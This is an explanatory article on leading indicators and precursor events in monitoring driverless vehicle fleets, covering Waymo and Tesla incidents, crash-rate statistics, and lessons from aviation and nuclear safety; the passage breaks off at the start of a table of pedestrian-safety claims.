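# Leading indicators and precursor events in the safety monitoring of deployed autonomous vehicles

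## How a self-driving vehicle drives, fails and is watched

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates thousands of these vehicles in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. They had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Safety monitoring of such a fleet means checking, while it carries passengers, whether it still drives as safely as its operator said it would. Operators and regulators count crashes. They also count events that did no serious harm, because some of these are precursor events, which share causes with accidents and could have become accidents in other circumstances.

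Braking for an object that is not there is a well-documented example, although the best record of it comes from cars supervised by a human. From 2022 to 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated complaints about Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. In the typical complaint described in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver could see nothing ahead in the lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator and carried on. NHTSA and Tesla together had about 25,900 reported incidents, none of which involved a crash.

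The risk from such an event depends partly on how close the car behind is. If a car slows by 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind has not yet braked, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres. At a normal following distance that hardly matters, but a tailgater 5 metres back would hit the car. NHTSA judged that the Teslas had not lost enough distance to cause collisions and closed the case without action, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

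### From sensors to steering

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a driverless taxi travelling at 30 mph, the taxi is about three seconds away. Three kinds of sensor detect the pedestrian. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures the shape and distance of objects. Cameras capture colour and detail, so the system can read signs and traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's vehicles also use a detailed stored map, which the company treats as one more input.

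Detection software turns this stream into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a size. Tracking links the pedestrian in the current list to the same pedestrian a fraction of a second earlier, which gives a speed and a direction. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, for example still in the road or back on the kerb. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control converts it into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second.

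Detection and prediction are nearly always done by machine-learning components, which developers train on data. Tracking may be learned or may use older statistical filters, and control usually remains conventional engineering. Planning used to rely largely on hand-written rules but is increasingly learned. The stages are also becoming less separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one learned model fuses the sensor data into objects and numerical summaries of the scene. A second model, which combines vision and language, interprets rare situations such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. Both feed a third model, which Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show producing both the predictions about other road users and the driving actions.

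Some developers go further towards a single "end-to-end" network that takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands, though the contrast with Waymo is easy to exaggerate. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the vision-language part of Waymo's system close to what Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe, with the sensor-fusion model as an addition. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that relying on one such network adds risk, because even the best models "still hallucinate". He was talking about competitors, so his claim deserves somewhat less weight. But the design does affect how failures can be investigated. If a system produces an explicit list of objects, an engineer can check whether a pedestrian was on it, whereas a pure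 end-to-end network might not produce one.

### Failure without a fault signal

Ordinary hardware often fails in ways that other equipment can detect. A camera with a cut cable sends no picture, and a short-circuited sensor may report an impossible value. Diagnostic software checks for missing messages and out-of-range values, and raises a fault when it finds one.

A learned component can be badly wrong without triggering any of these checks. The detector outputs a list of objects. If it misses a pedestrian or mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the list has a missing or extra entry but still arrives on time and in the right format. The later stages then work as designed, but from a false description of the street.

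Detectors attach confidence scores to their answers, but the same network computes the score, and it can be high for a wrong answer. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of a missed detection, but they can't measure it directly while the vehicle is driving, because that would take a second, correct account of where the pedestrians are, which the vehicle doesn't have. They have to rely on proxies. Developers can run several differently trained networks and measure how much they disagree, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. They can also record darkness, weather and speed, all of which affect how well perception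 works. These proxies help, but networks trained on similar data may all miss the same pedestrian and so show no disagreement.

Prediction errors are just as hard to notice. Waymo's software has long included features that keep a vehicle from holding up buses and other priority traffic. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus could compute that it was in someone's way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice that US law requires from a manufacturer. No collision followed, and the sensors were fully functional throughout. The problem arose from the interaction between the new prediction method and an older feature that had not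 caused it before.

Waymo runs a separate safety layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the vehicle follows it. This can catch a bad plan, but it is less clear how it could catch a plan that would be sound if the road were as the software perceived it, at least where the check relies on the same description of the scene as the plan does. Waymo had described the layer by December 2025. In May 2026, seven of its vehicles drove between cones into San Francisco Bay Area freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed such entries to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

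Those two errors look the same from the roadside. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had a similar problem with unexpected braking, and the updates that reduced it improved perception, prediction and planning, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. An outside observer who counts events learns that something is wrong but little about which part of the system is at fault.

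### Who has to react

Who or what must respond to a failure depends on the vehicle's level of driving automation, as defined by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise constantly and correct errors at once. The Teslas that braked when nothing was in the way were running Level 2 systems. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, and only these count as automated driving systems under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 3 system lets the user stop supervising, but the user must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle must handle failures itself within the conditions it was built for, and a Level 5 vehicle must do so in all conditions.

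A main purpose of the 2021 revision was to clarify the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Lawmakers now base duties on this distinction. Xinhua's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) reported that China's first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Ji Xuehong, an academic quoted there, described a rule under which a driver who does not respond to a takeover request within ten seconds is responsible for what follows.

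The level of automation also affects what evidence a failure leaves. When a driver is supervising, many failures end in a takeover, which the vehicle can log. Without a supervising driver, they end in a stop, a call for help, or a manoeuvre that nobody corrects.

Four terms describe how a driverless vehicle copes, and California's rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, define all of them. (The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits.)

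The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day. An operator can shrink it quickly when something goes wrong. According to NHTSA, after trouble with flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a stopgap while engineers developed the permanent remedy.

If the system fails, or the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. California's definition does not specify where the vehicle must stop. A taxi that pulls into a parking bay clearly meets the definition, but one that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or be hit from behind, even though it is also stable and stopped. Ji understood the Chinese standard to require pulling over.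 California has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

Often a vehicle needs only remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information or a revised task, such as a route around a blocked street, while the automated system keeps driving. Steering or braking from a distance is remote driving, which the rules treat separately.

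### The argument that monitoring tests

Before a developer may test on California's roads, it must describe its safety case to the DMV. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The evidence must cover malfunctions (functional safety), harm from a system that is working as built (safety of the intended function), artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The developer must also explain how it investigates the root causes of incidents. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations took the same approach in the international rules for driverless systems that it adopted on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported.

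Such an argument divides the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into narrower claims, one of which might be that it remains stopped for a stopped school bus. Each narrower claim rests on test results and assumptions. Some assumptions concern the future, for example that the streets will resemble the test scenes or that a later software change will not change behaviour that earlier tests had confirmed. Nobody can verify these before launch. Waymo's school-bus release violated an assumption about software changes within weeks.

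### What a fleet records, and what each release changes

The main record is the vehicle's log, which typically holds sensor data and the system's internal states, such as the objects it detected, the trajectory it chose and any faults it reported. Operators add records of interventions, which cover what remote assistants advised, when a test driver took the wheel and when a crew had to retrieve a car.

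Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles each week, too many for staff to review. The company therefore uses a learned model, the Critic, to search the logs for poor driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and leaves the hardest cases to engineers. Waymo says it needs a strong Critic because the driving software would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the company builds both from the same underlying model, so they may misread the same scene.

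Evidence from outside the company, such as rider complaints, police citations and other people's video, is therefore especially valuable. Waymo's field monitoring found the first known school-bus event, on 22 September 2025, without the help of a citation. But media reports led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Good Morning America reported that cameras on school buses in Austin had filmed the violations, and that school officials had counted at least 19 since August. Waymo's recall notice lists 12 citations. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and neither is a full count of the violations.

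Software releases complicate every such count, because the software involved in last month's events may since have been replaced. Waymo deployed its August 2025 release broadly only in mid-September, then replaced it vehicle by vehicle between 5 and 17 November with a hotfix outside the normal schedule. For almost two weeks the fleet ran both versions, so a fleet-wide rate for those days is an average across the two. The hotfix also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to any one change. Similarly, a total such as 200 million miles combines the records of many versions, most of which are no longer in use. California does require developers to state the software version on each test vehicle they register.

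Monitoring also changes the software. When the Critic flags a poor manoeuvre, Waymo generates a better one, trains the software on it, tests the result in simulation and includes it in a later release. Failures that monitoring detects should therefore become rarer over time, but this process doesn't correct the failures that monitoring misses, so a falling count of flagged events may overstate how much the driving has improved.

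Tesla's braking complaints had most of these problems. In mid-2021 the company dropped radar and relied on cameras alone, and NHTSA found behaviour in the data consistent with that timing. Complaints to the regulator then rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, but the rise also coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation. Tesla released software updates to address the braking in February and March 2022. Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, and there were 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA's summary gives no figures per mile driven with the system on, so the fall may be due to better software, or owners may have stopped reporting the problem.

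## Why safety monitoring cannot wait for accidents

Tesla owners complained about sudden braking often enough for the regulator to see a rise in complaints within weeks. Serious crashes rarely reveal a problem that quickly, which is the main reason to monitor precursor events as well.

Serious accidents are rare, so they provide evidence slowly. Precursors are much more frequent, and if they share causes with accidents, a change in their frequency can warn of a change in accident risk before accidents reveal it. Simple arithmetic supports the claims about frequency. Whether precursors share causes with accidents is harder to establish, and most critics of precursor monitoring dispute that claim.

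### How rare serious crashes are

In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, or 1.20 per 100 million miles driven (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*). That is about one death per 83 million miles, for human drivers of all abilities.

Waymo, where Scanlon and colleagues work, has the largest driverless record. Through June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer where an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58.

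These comparisons cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Police records also miss many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries, using a national estimate that may not fit each city, so the other two figures probably make human drivers look somewhat better than they are. Waymo did the analysis itself, although the crash reports and mileage data behind it are public. None of these problems looks big enough to account for an 82% difference. The record is good evidence that the service has so far injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but much weaker evidence about whether newly installed software is as safe as the version it replaced.

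### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of such a record is e^(−λn). Statisticians usually rule out rates so high that they would produce this record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. A million miles without a death therefore shows only that the rate is probably below three per million miles, which is about 250 times the rate for human drivers.

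Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They treated each mile as a trial that the vehicle passes with probability *R*. To show with confidence *C* that the vehicle is at least that reliable, it must drive *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*) miles without failing. Human driving at the time resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives an *R* of 0.9999999891. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least that safe would therefore take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

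That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer vehicles would need to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer. Injury rates take fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show a lower rate.

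Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match the RAND figure and exceed the roughly 250 million that the same formula gives with the 2024 death rate. But the formula assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. In San Francisco in January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo was hardly to blame, but its crash figures, like the human figures it uses for comparison, include every collision regardless of fault. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes.

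National deaths per mile are also the wrong benchmark for a city taxi service, because city streets differ from the national mix of roads and the two rates use different units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. An analyst who compares crashes per mile for humans with crashed vehicles per mile for a robotaxi fleet will make the robotaxis look twice as dangerous as they are.

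### Why the miles do not simply add up

The rule of three also assumes that the same driver drove every mile under the same conditions. EVMagz reported that Waymo's total was 96 million miles in June 2025, so almost two-thirds of today's total comes from the twelve months after that. Those months included the software release that drove past stopped school buses, the hotfix that replaced it, and many other changes. By July 2026 Waymo was also testing its sixth-generation driving system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and preparing to remove the human specialists in four more cities. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an earlier version drove, because the software and vehicles keep changing.

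The streets a fleet drives on can also change. Scanlon and colleagues describe research on an automated fleet in San Francisco that first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet served denser districts, and the human crash rate on the streets it used was more than 30% above that average. A change like this could raise a fleet's crashes per mile even if it drove no worse. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate it compares itself with for location, but can't adjust it for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

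Waymo defends pooling by arguing that dividing the miles into smaller portions makes every comparison less certain. It also notes that studies of automatic emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers. That is a fair defence for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far. To judge whether a new release is safe, the company relies on tests before deployment. Old miles can still provide some evidence about a new release if the developer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, a condition Waymo's school-bus release would not have met.

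Without the miles driven on earlier software releases, there is very little data for judging a new one. Waymo had reported just over 220 million miles through March 2026, and its fleet added about 50 million in the following quarter, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a release that stays on the road for two months drives about 33 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance is 0.4. For a release twice as dangerous, the expected number is 0.7, and there is still an even chance that it would have none.

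### How long it takes to notice a doubled rate

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and receives a release that doubles the rate of some event. The operator wants a test that detects a doubling 80% of the time and raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

Counts of independent events typically vary by about the square root of their expected number. If the old software would have produced 8 events over some distance, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and a count above roughly 12.7 would be unusual enough to justify an alarm. With the rate doubled, the expected count is 16 and the standard deviation is 4, so about four counts in five will exceed that threshold. Writing *m* for the number expected at the old rate, the two requirements meet where *m* + 1.645√*m* = 2*m* − 0.842√(2*m*), which gives *m* ≈ 8. (An exact calculation gives about 9, because events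 come in whole numbers.)

The operator needs enough driving to have produced about 8 events at the old rate. For a severe crash that occurs 0.02 times per million miles, that means 400 million miles, which would take the fleet 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. For a precursor that occurs 100 times per million miles, it means 80,000 miles, which the fleet covers in about 13 hours.

The same calculation with Waymo's own crash rates, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, gives the following waits.

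| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 720 million | 3.5 years |
| Crash injuring a pedestrian | 0.026 | 310 million | 1.5 years |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 28 million | 7 weeks |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 12 million | 3 weeks |
| Illustrative precursor | 100 | 80,000 | 3.4 hours |

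Because three weeks is a short wait, the argument that accidents come too late is weaker for a very large fleet than it was for Google's 55 cars. But a software fault is unlikely to double every kind of crash at once. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles and only 7 injured pedestrians. A fault that doubled the pedestrian crashes would raise the total by about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance. To detect it, the operator would have to track pedestrian crashes separately for a year and a half, by which time it would have deployed and replaced many other releases.

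Thirteen hours is too optimistic because the calculation assumes that events occur independently, and one badly marked road closure can trigger events in dozens of cars in an evening. The thirteen hours may also fall mostly at night, when the old rate was different. A careful operator would compare whole weeks, or run the old and new software side by side on the same streets. A team that tests 20 unrelated indicators every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm a week.

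### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

Fast evidence is useful only if the events being counted are related to crashes. The classic argument for such a link comes from factories. Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, published a similar triangle based on about 1.75 million accident reports, with 600 near misses for each serious injury. Many companies concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

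The evidence for Heinrich's original ratio is poor. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody has been able to find the records behind it. The more important objection is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Cuts and sprained ankles make up much of a refinery's injury record, but a campaign against slippery floors does nothing to prevent the explosions that kill workers. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The panel that investigated the company's safety practices, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe.

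Waymo's figures allow a rough test of whether minor and serious crashes occur in a fixed ratio. Human drivers in its service areas have about 18 crashes with any injury for every crash with a serious one. This ratio is fairly stable, at between 17 and 20 in four of the five areas and about 29 in Atlanta. Waymo's own ratio is about 60 to 1. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would give an estimate of about 10 serious ones, roughly three times the actual 3. If that ratio held for Waymo, the probability of 3 or fewer would be around 1%. Differences in reporting may explain part of the gap, since Waymo counts any alleged injury and sometimes can't obtain the police report that would confirm a serious one. But the mix of crashes differs too. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 40% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and only 8% of Waymo's,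 while front-to-rear collisions make up 17% and 48% respectively.

The number of serious accidents equals how often each kind of precursor occurs multiplied by the chance that it turns into a serious accident, added up over all kinds. The ratio of accidents to precursors therefore stays fixed only while the mix of precursors and each of those chances stay the same. A new software release can change the mix, and a move from city streets to freeways can change the chances, because the same unexpected stop is more dangerous at 65 mph than at 25.

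Heinrich's defenders can reply that his original ratio was for accidents "of the same kind", a condition many companies ignored when they adopted the triangle. The modern version of this reply is that only precursors on a known causal path to a serious accident should count. Some industries already report such precursors separately. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026), a supplement to the oil and gas producers' association's main report, is devoted to events that members classify as having high potential. For a self-driving taxi, driving past a stopped school bus would qualify, because a child may be crossing in front of the bus. So would entering a closed freeway lane where people are working. California barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways in November 2026 after such entries, although none had caused a collision. Stopping too far from the kerb to pick up a passenger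 mostly would not qualify, however often it happened.

This reply seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it makes monitoring more demanding.

### Aviation: one report and a million flights

To prevent an accident, people have to recognize how it could happen and warn those at risk. The aviation industry learned this from the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. While approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, the crew descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly and confusion over air traffic control terms. They also discovered that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach six weeks earlier, as NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts. The United pilots had reported it to their company,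 which warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no established way to pass the warning quickly to other airlines.

Here a single precursor, with the same cause and in the same place, was enough warning without any statistics. The response was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976. The FAA pays for it, and NASA runs it so that pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to someone other than their regulator. In its first 20 years it processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts.

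Voluntary reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring rates, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report. Tesla's braking complaints had the same weakness. Flight-data monitoring largely avoids it by using recordings from routine flights. Software compares each flight with preset limits, such as those on speed or rate of descent during the approach, and flags any flight that exceeds them. Analysts then check whether a flagged event is isolated or part of a trend, according to Airbus' *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)*. The FAA says the data can also be used to check objectively whether a correction has worked. Some US airlines had only recently begun to analyse uneventful flights when Congress's auditors reviewed the practice in *Aviation Safety* (1997). By 2008, twenty US airlines did so routinely,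 according to *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

A driverless fleet's logs resemble flight data but are richer because they also describe the surroundings. However, city driving mostly lacks the standard procedures that airlines follow. A runway approach has a target speed and path, so a deviation from either can signal a problem. Passing a double-parked van has no single correct speed, and hard braking may be a mistake or exactly what the situation required.

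### Nuclear power: weighing each event

The US nuclear industry went furthest in quantifying precursors. In 1978 a committee reviewing the first major risk study of nuclear plants recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors as they occurred. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, soon after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

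Analysts in the programme estimate how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core. They start from an event tree, a diagram that begins with a disturbance, such as the loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. They assign a failure probability of 1 to whatever failed, keep the normal probability for everything else, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

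In a simplified example with invented numbers, a nuclear plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If both fail, the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. With both generators available, and failures independent, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator has already broken down, the chance is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. Even when neither event harms anyone, the second was 50 times as likely to lead to core damage.

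When equipment was out of service but nothing disturbed the plant, analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose over that period. Broadly, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The highest scores in its list are 0.4 for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, and 0.3 for a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California.

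These weights matter because simple counts can mislead. In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports from plants and screened out 141 at the first stage. It identified ten precursors that year, one of them from an inspection rather than a report. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

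The scores do not predict which accident will come next. In September 1977, a pressure-relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC scores the Davis-Besse event at one in a thousand, the lowest value that still counts as significant and far below Rancho Seco. That event is also easy to pick out in hindsight. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports for the years 1969 to 1979 and selected 169 precursors.

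Changes in method can also distort trends. The NRC changed its selection criteria and risk models so often that Sattison considered it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the reports of the programme's first decades. The same problem arises with driverless fleets whenever an operator redefines an event or improves the software that detects it.

Applying the nuclear method to vehicles would also require probabilities that are hard to obtain. A reactor has a limited set of safety systems, and plants have tested pumps and generators of similar design for decades. The comparable number for a robotaxi might be the chance that it fails to detect a worker after entering a construction zone. That chance depends on a learned component whose errors are hard to observe and whose next version may behave differently. Estimating crash risk from close calls, which a later section covers, is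 meant to avoid this problem by using the distances and speeds in each encounter.

Even an incomplete risk model without good probabilities is useful, because analysts can check whether the events they observe fit into it. Sattison notes that if a noteworthy event doesn't fit anywhere, the model may be inadequate. Driving software can fail in ways its developers did not list, so one such event may deserve more attention than a modest rise in a familiar type of event.

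## Leading indicators, lagging indicators and safety performance indicators

The operator of a driverless fleet can check events against the fleet's safety case, although the fleet has no event tree like a reactor's. The operator must first turn the events into measures. For example, a near miss with a cyclist is a precursor event, and the number of such near misses per million miles is an indicator. The indicator depends on what the operator counts as a near miss and on how far the fleet drove.

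A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as injury crashes per million miles. A leading indicator changes before accident rates do, early enough for someone to act. The RAND Corporation's 2018 framework for automated vehicles defined the terms a little differently. According to Occupational Health & Safety's summary, *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), leading measures are driving behaviours that correlate with safety outcomes, and lagging measures are the outcomes themselves.

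Many leading indicators change before the crash count only because they track more frequent events, which reveal sooner that the vehicle has already become more dangerous. For example, if a software release doubles the number of pedestrians that a vehicle detects too late, the risk of hitting one rises that same day, but the crash count takes longer to show it. Other leading indicators measure something earlier in the chain of causes and can give a warning before the vehicle has driven anywhere.

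Suppose a detector becomes slow to recognise pedestrians in dark clothing because its new training data contained too few night scenes. The developer could have measured the share of night scenes before the release. Late detections begin on the first night, a near miss follows within days, and a collision follows perhaps a year later. The near miss is a leading indicator of the collision but a lagging indicator of the late detections and the flaw in the data.

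People may classify the same indicator differently and both be right. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) lists interventions by human drivers as lagging indicators, together with accidents. Others treat interventions as leading indicators because they reveal software problems that have already occurred but may not yet have caused a crash.

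The link to harm weakens with each step up the chain, and most late detections lead to no harm. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for both leading and lagging indicators. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. The standard also highly recommends that developers compare the predictions from their leading indicators with what the lagging ones later showed, and recalibrate. This comparison shows whether a measure is in fact a leading indicator, but for serious crashes it can take years.

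### A measure, a threshold and a claim

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. With Aaron Kane he worked out a strict definition of its central term in a blog post, Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). A safety performance indicator, or SPI, consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, and it belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. (Koopman goes further and calls it falsified.)

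The threshold is needed to judge whether a measured value is acceptable. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough in a car whose lidar detects them, but unacceptable in a car that has only cameras. Engineers use the claim to identify which part of the argument to repair.

By this definition, most of what an operator measures is not an SPI. Koopman gives the example of how smoothly the car takes corners. Passengers care about smoothness, so it is a useful key performance indicator, the general business term for a measure of how well a product is doing. Sloppy control might be associated with a higher crash rate, but until someone argues that it is, smoothness is not tied to a safety claim.

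A measurement of ride comfort can become a safety indicator if it is tied to a claim in the safety case. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, a set of slides (Koopman, 2021), mentions a low-speed shuttle in Ohio that made an emergency stop for a false alarm in 2020 and injured a passenger. An operator whose safety case claims that the vehicle's own braking does not hurt passengers could attach a deceleration limit to that claim, which would make deceleration a safety indicator.

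An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which acts inside one vehicle, for instance by shutting a system down. Many SPI violations are visible only across a fleet. Koopman gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million km. Suppose a fleet has one such incident in its first 10 million km. If the true rate is exactly the allowed rate, the chance of at least one incident in that distance is about 10%, so the claim may still be sound. The chance of two or more is below 0.5%.

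Aviation uses the term "safety performance indicator" more loosely. It treats the indicator and its target as separate, and the Flight Safety Foundation found "significant variability" in how the industry defines and uses both.

The indicators in UL 4600 cover much more than driving behaviour. Koopman sorts them into four kinds in Safe Autonomy's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020). The first is system-level measures, including collisions, near misses and traffic violations. The second measures whether hazards and faults are as rare as the designers assumed. The third measures how often the vehicle encounters something unexpected, and the fourth measures how often its fallbacks activate and how often they succeed.

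Checking assumptions is the least obvious of these and possibly the most valuable, since redundancy can hide a fault completely. Koopman imagines a car with two computers, either of which can drive it. The designers assumed that each would fail once a year, but one fails every ten minutes, and nobody notices because the other takes over. If both failed that often and took five seconds to restart, they would be down at the same time about once every ten hours of driving. Under the designers' assumption, this would happen roughly once every three million years.

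Boeing underestimated the rate of battery problems on its 787 airliner by a factor of nearly 400. It expected one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, cites this case in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015), which proposes deriving leading indicators from the assumptions that engineers made about why accidents would not happen.

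### A claim tree for pedestrians

Koopman's slides break the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into smaller claims: that it detects them, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it can't. The version below adds a claim about prediction and gives each claim an indicator with an invented threshold. An encounter is any time a pedestrian crosses the vehicle's path or is about to.

| Claim | Indicator | Exposure | Threshold |
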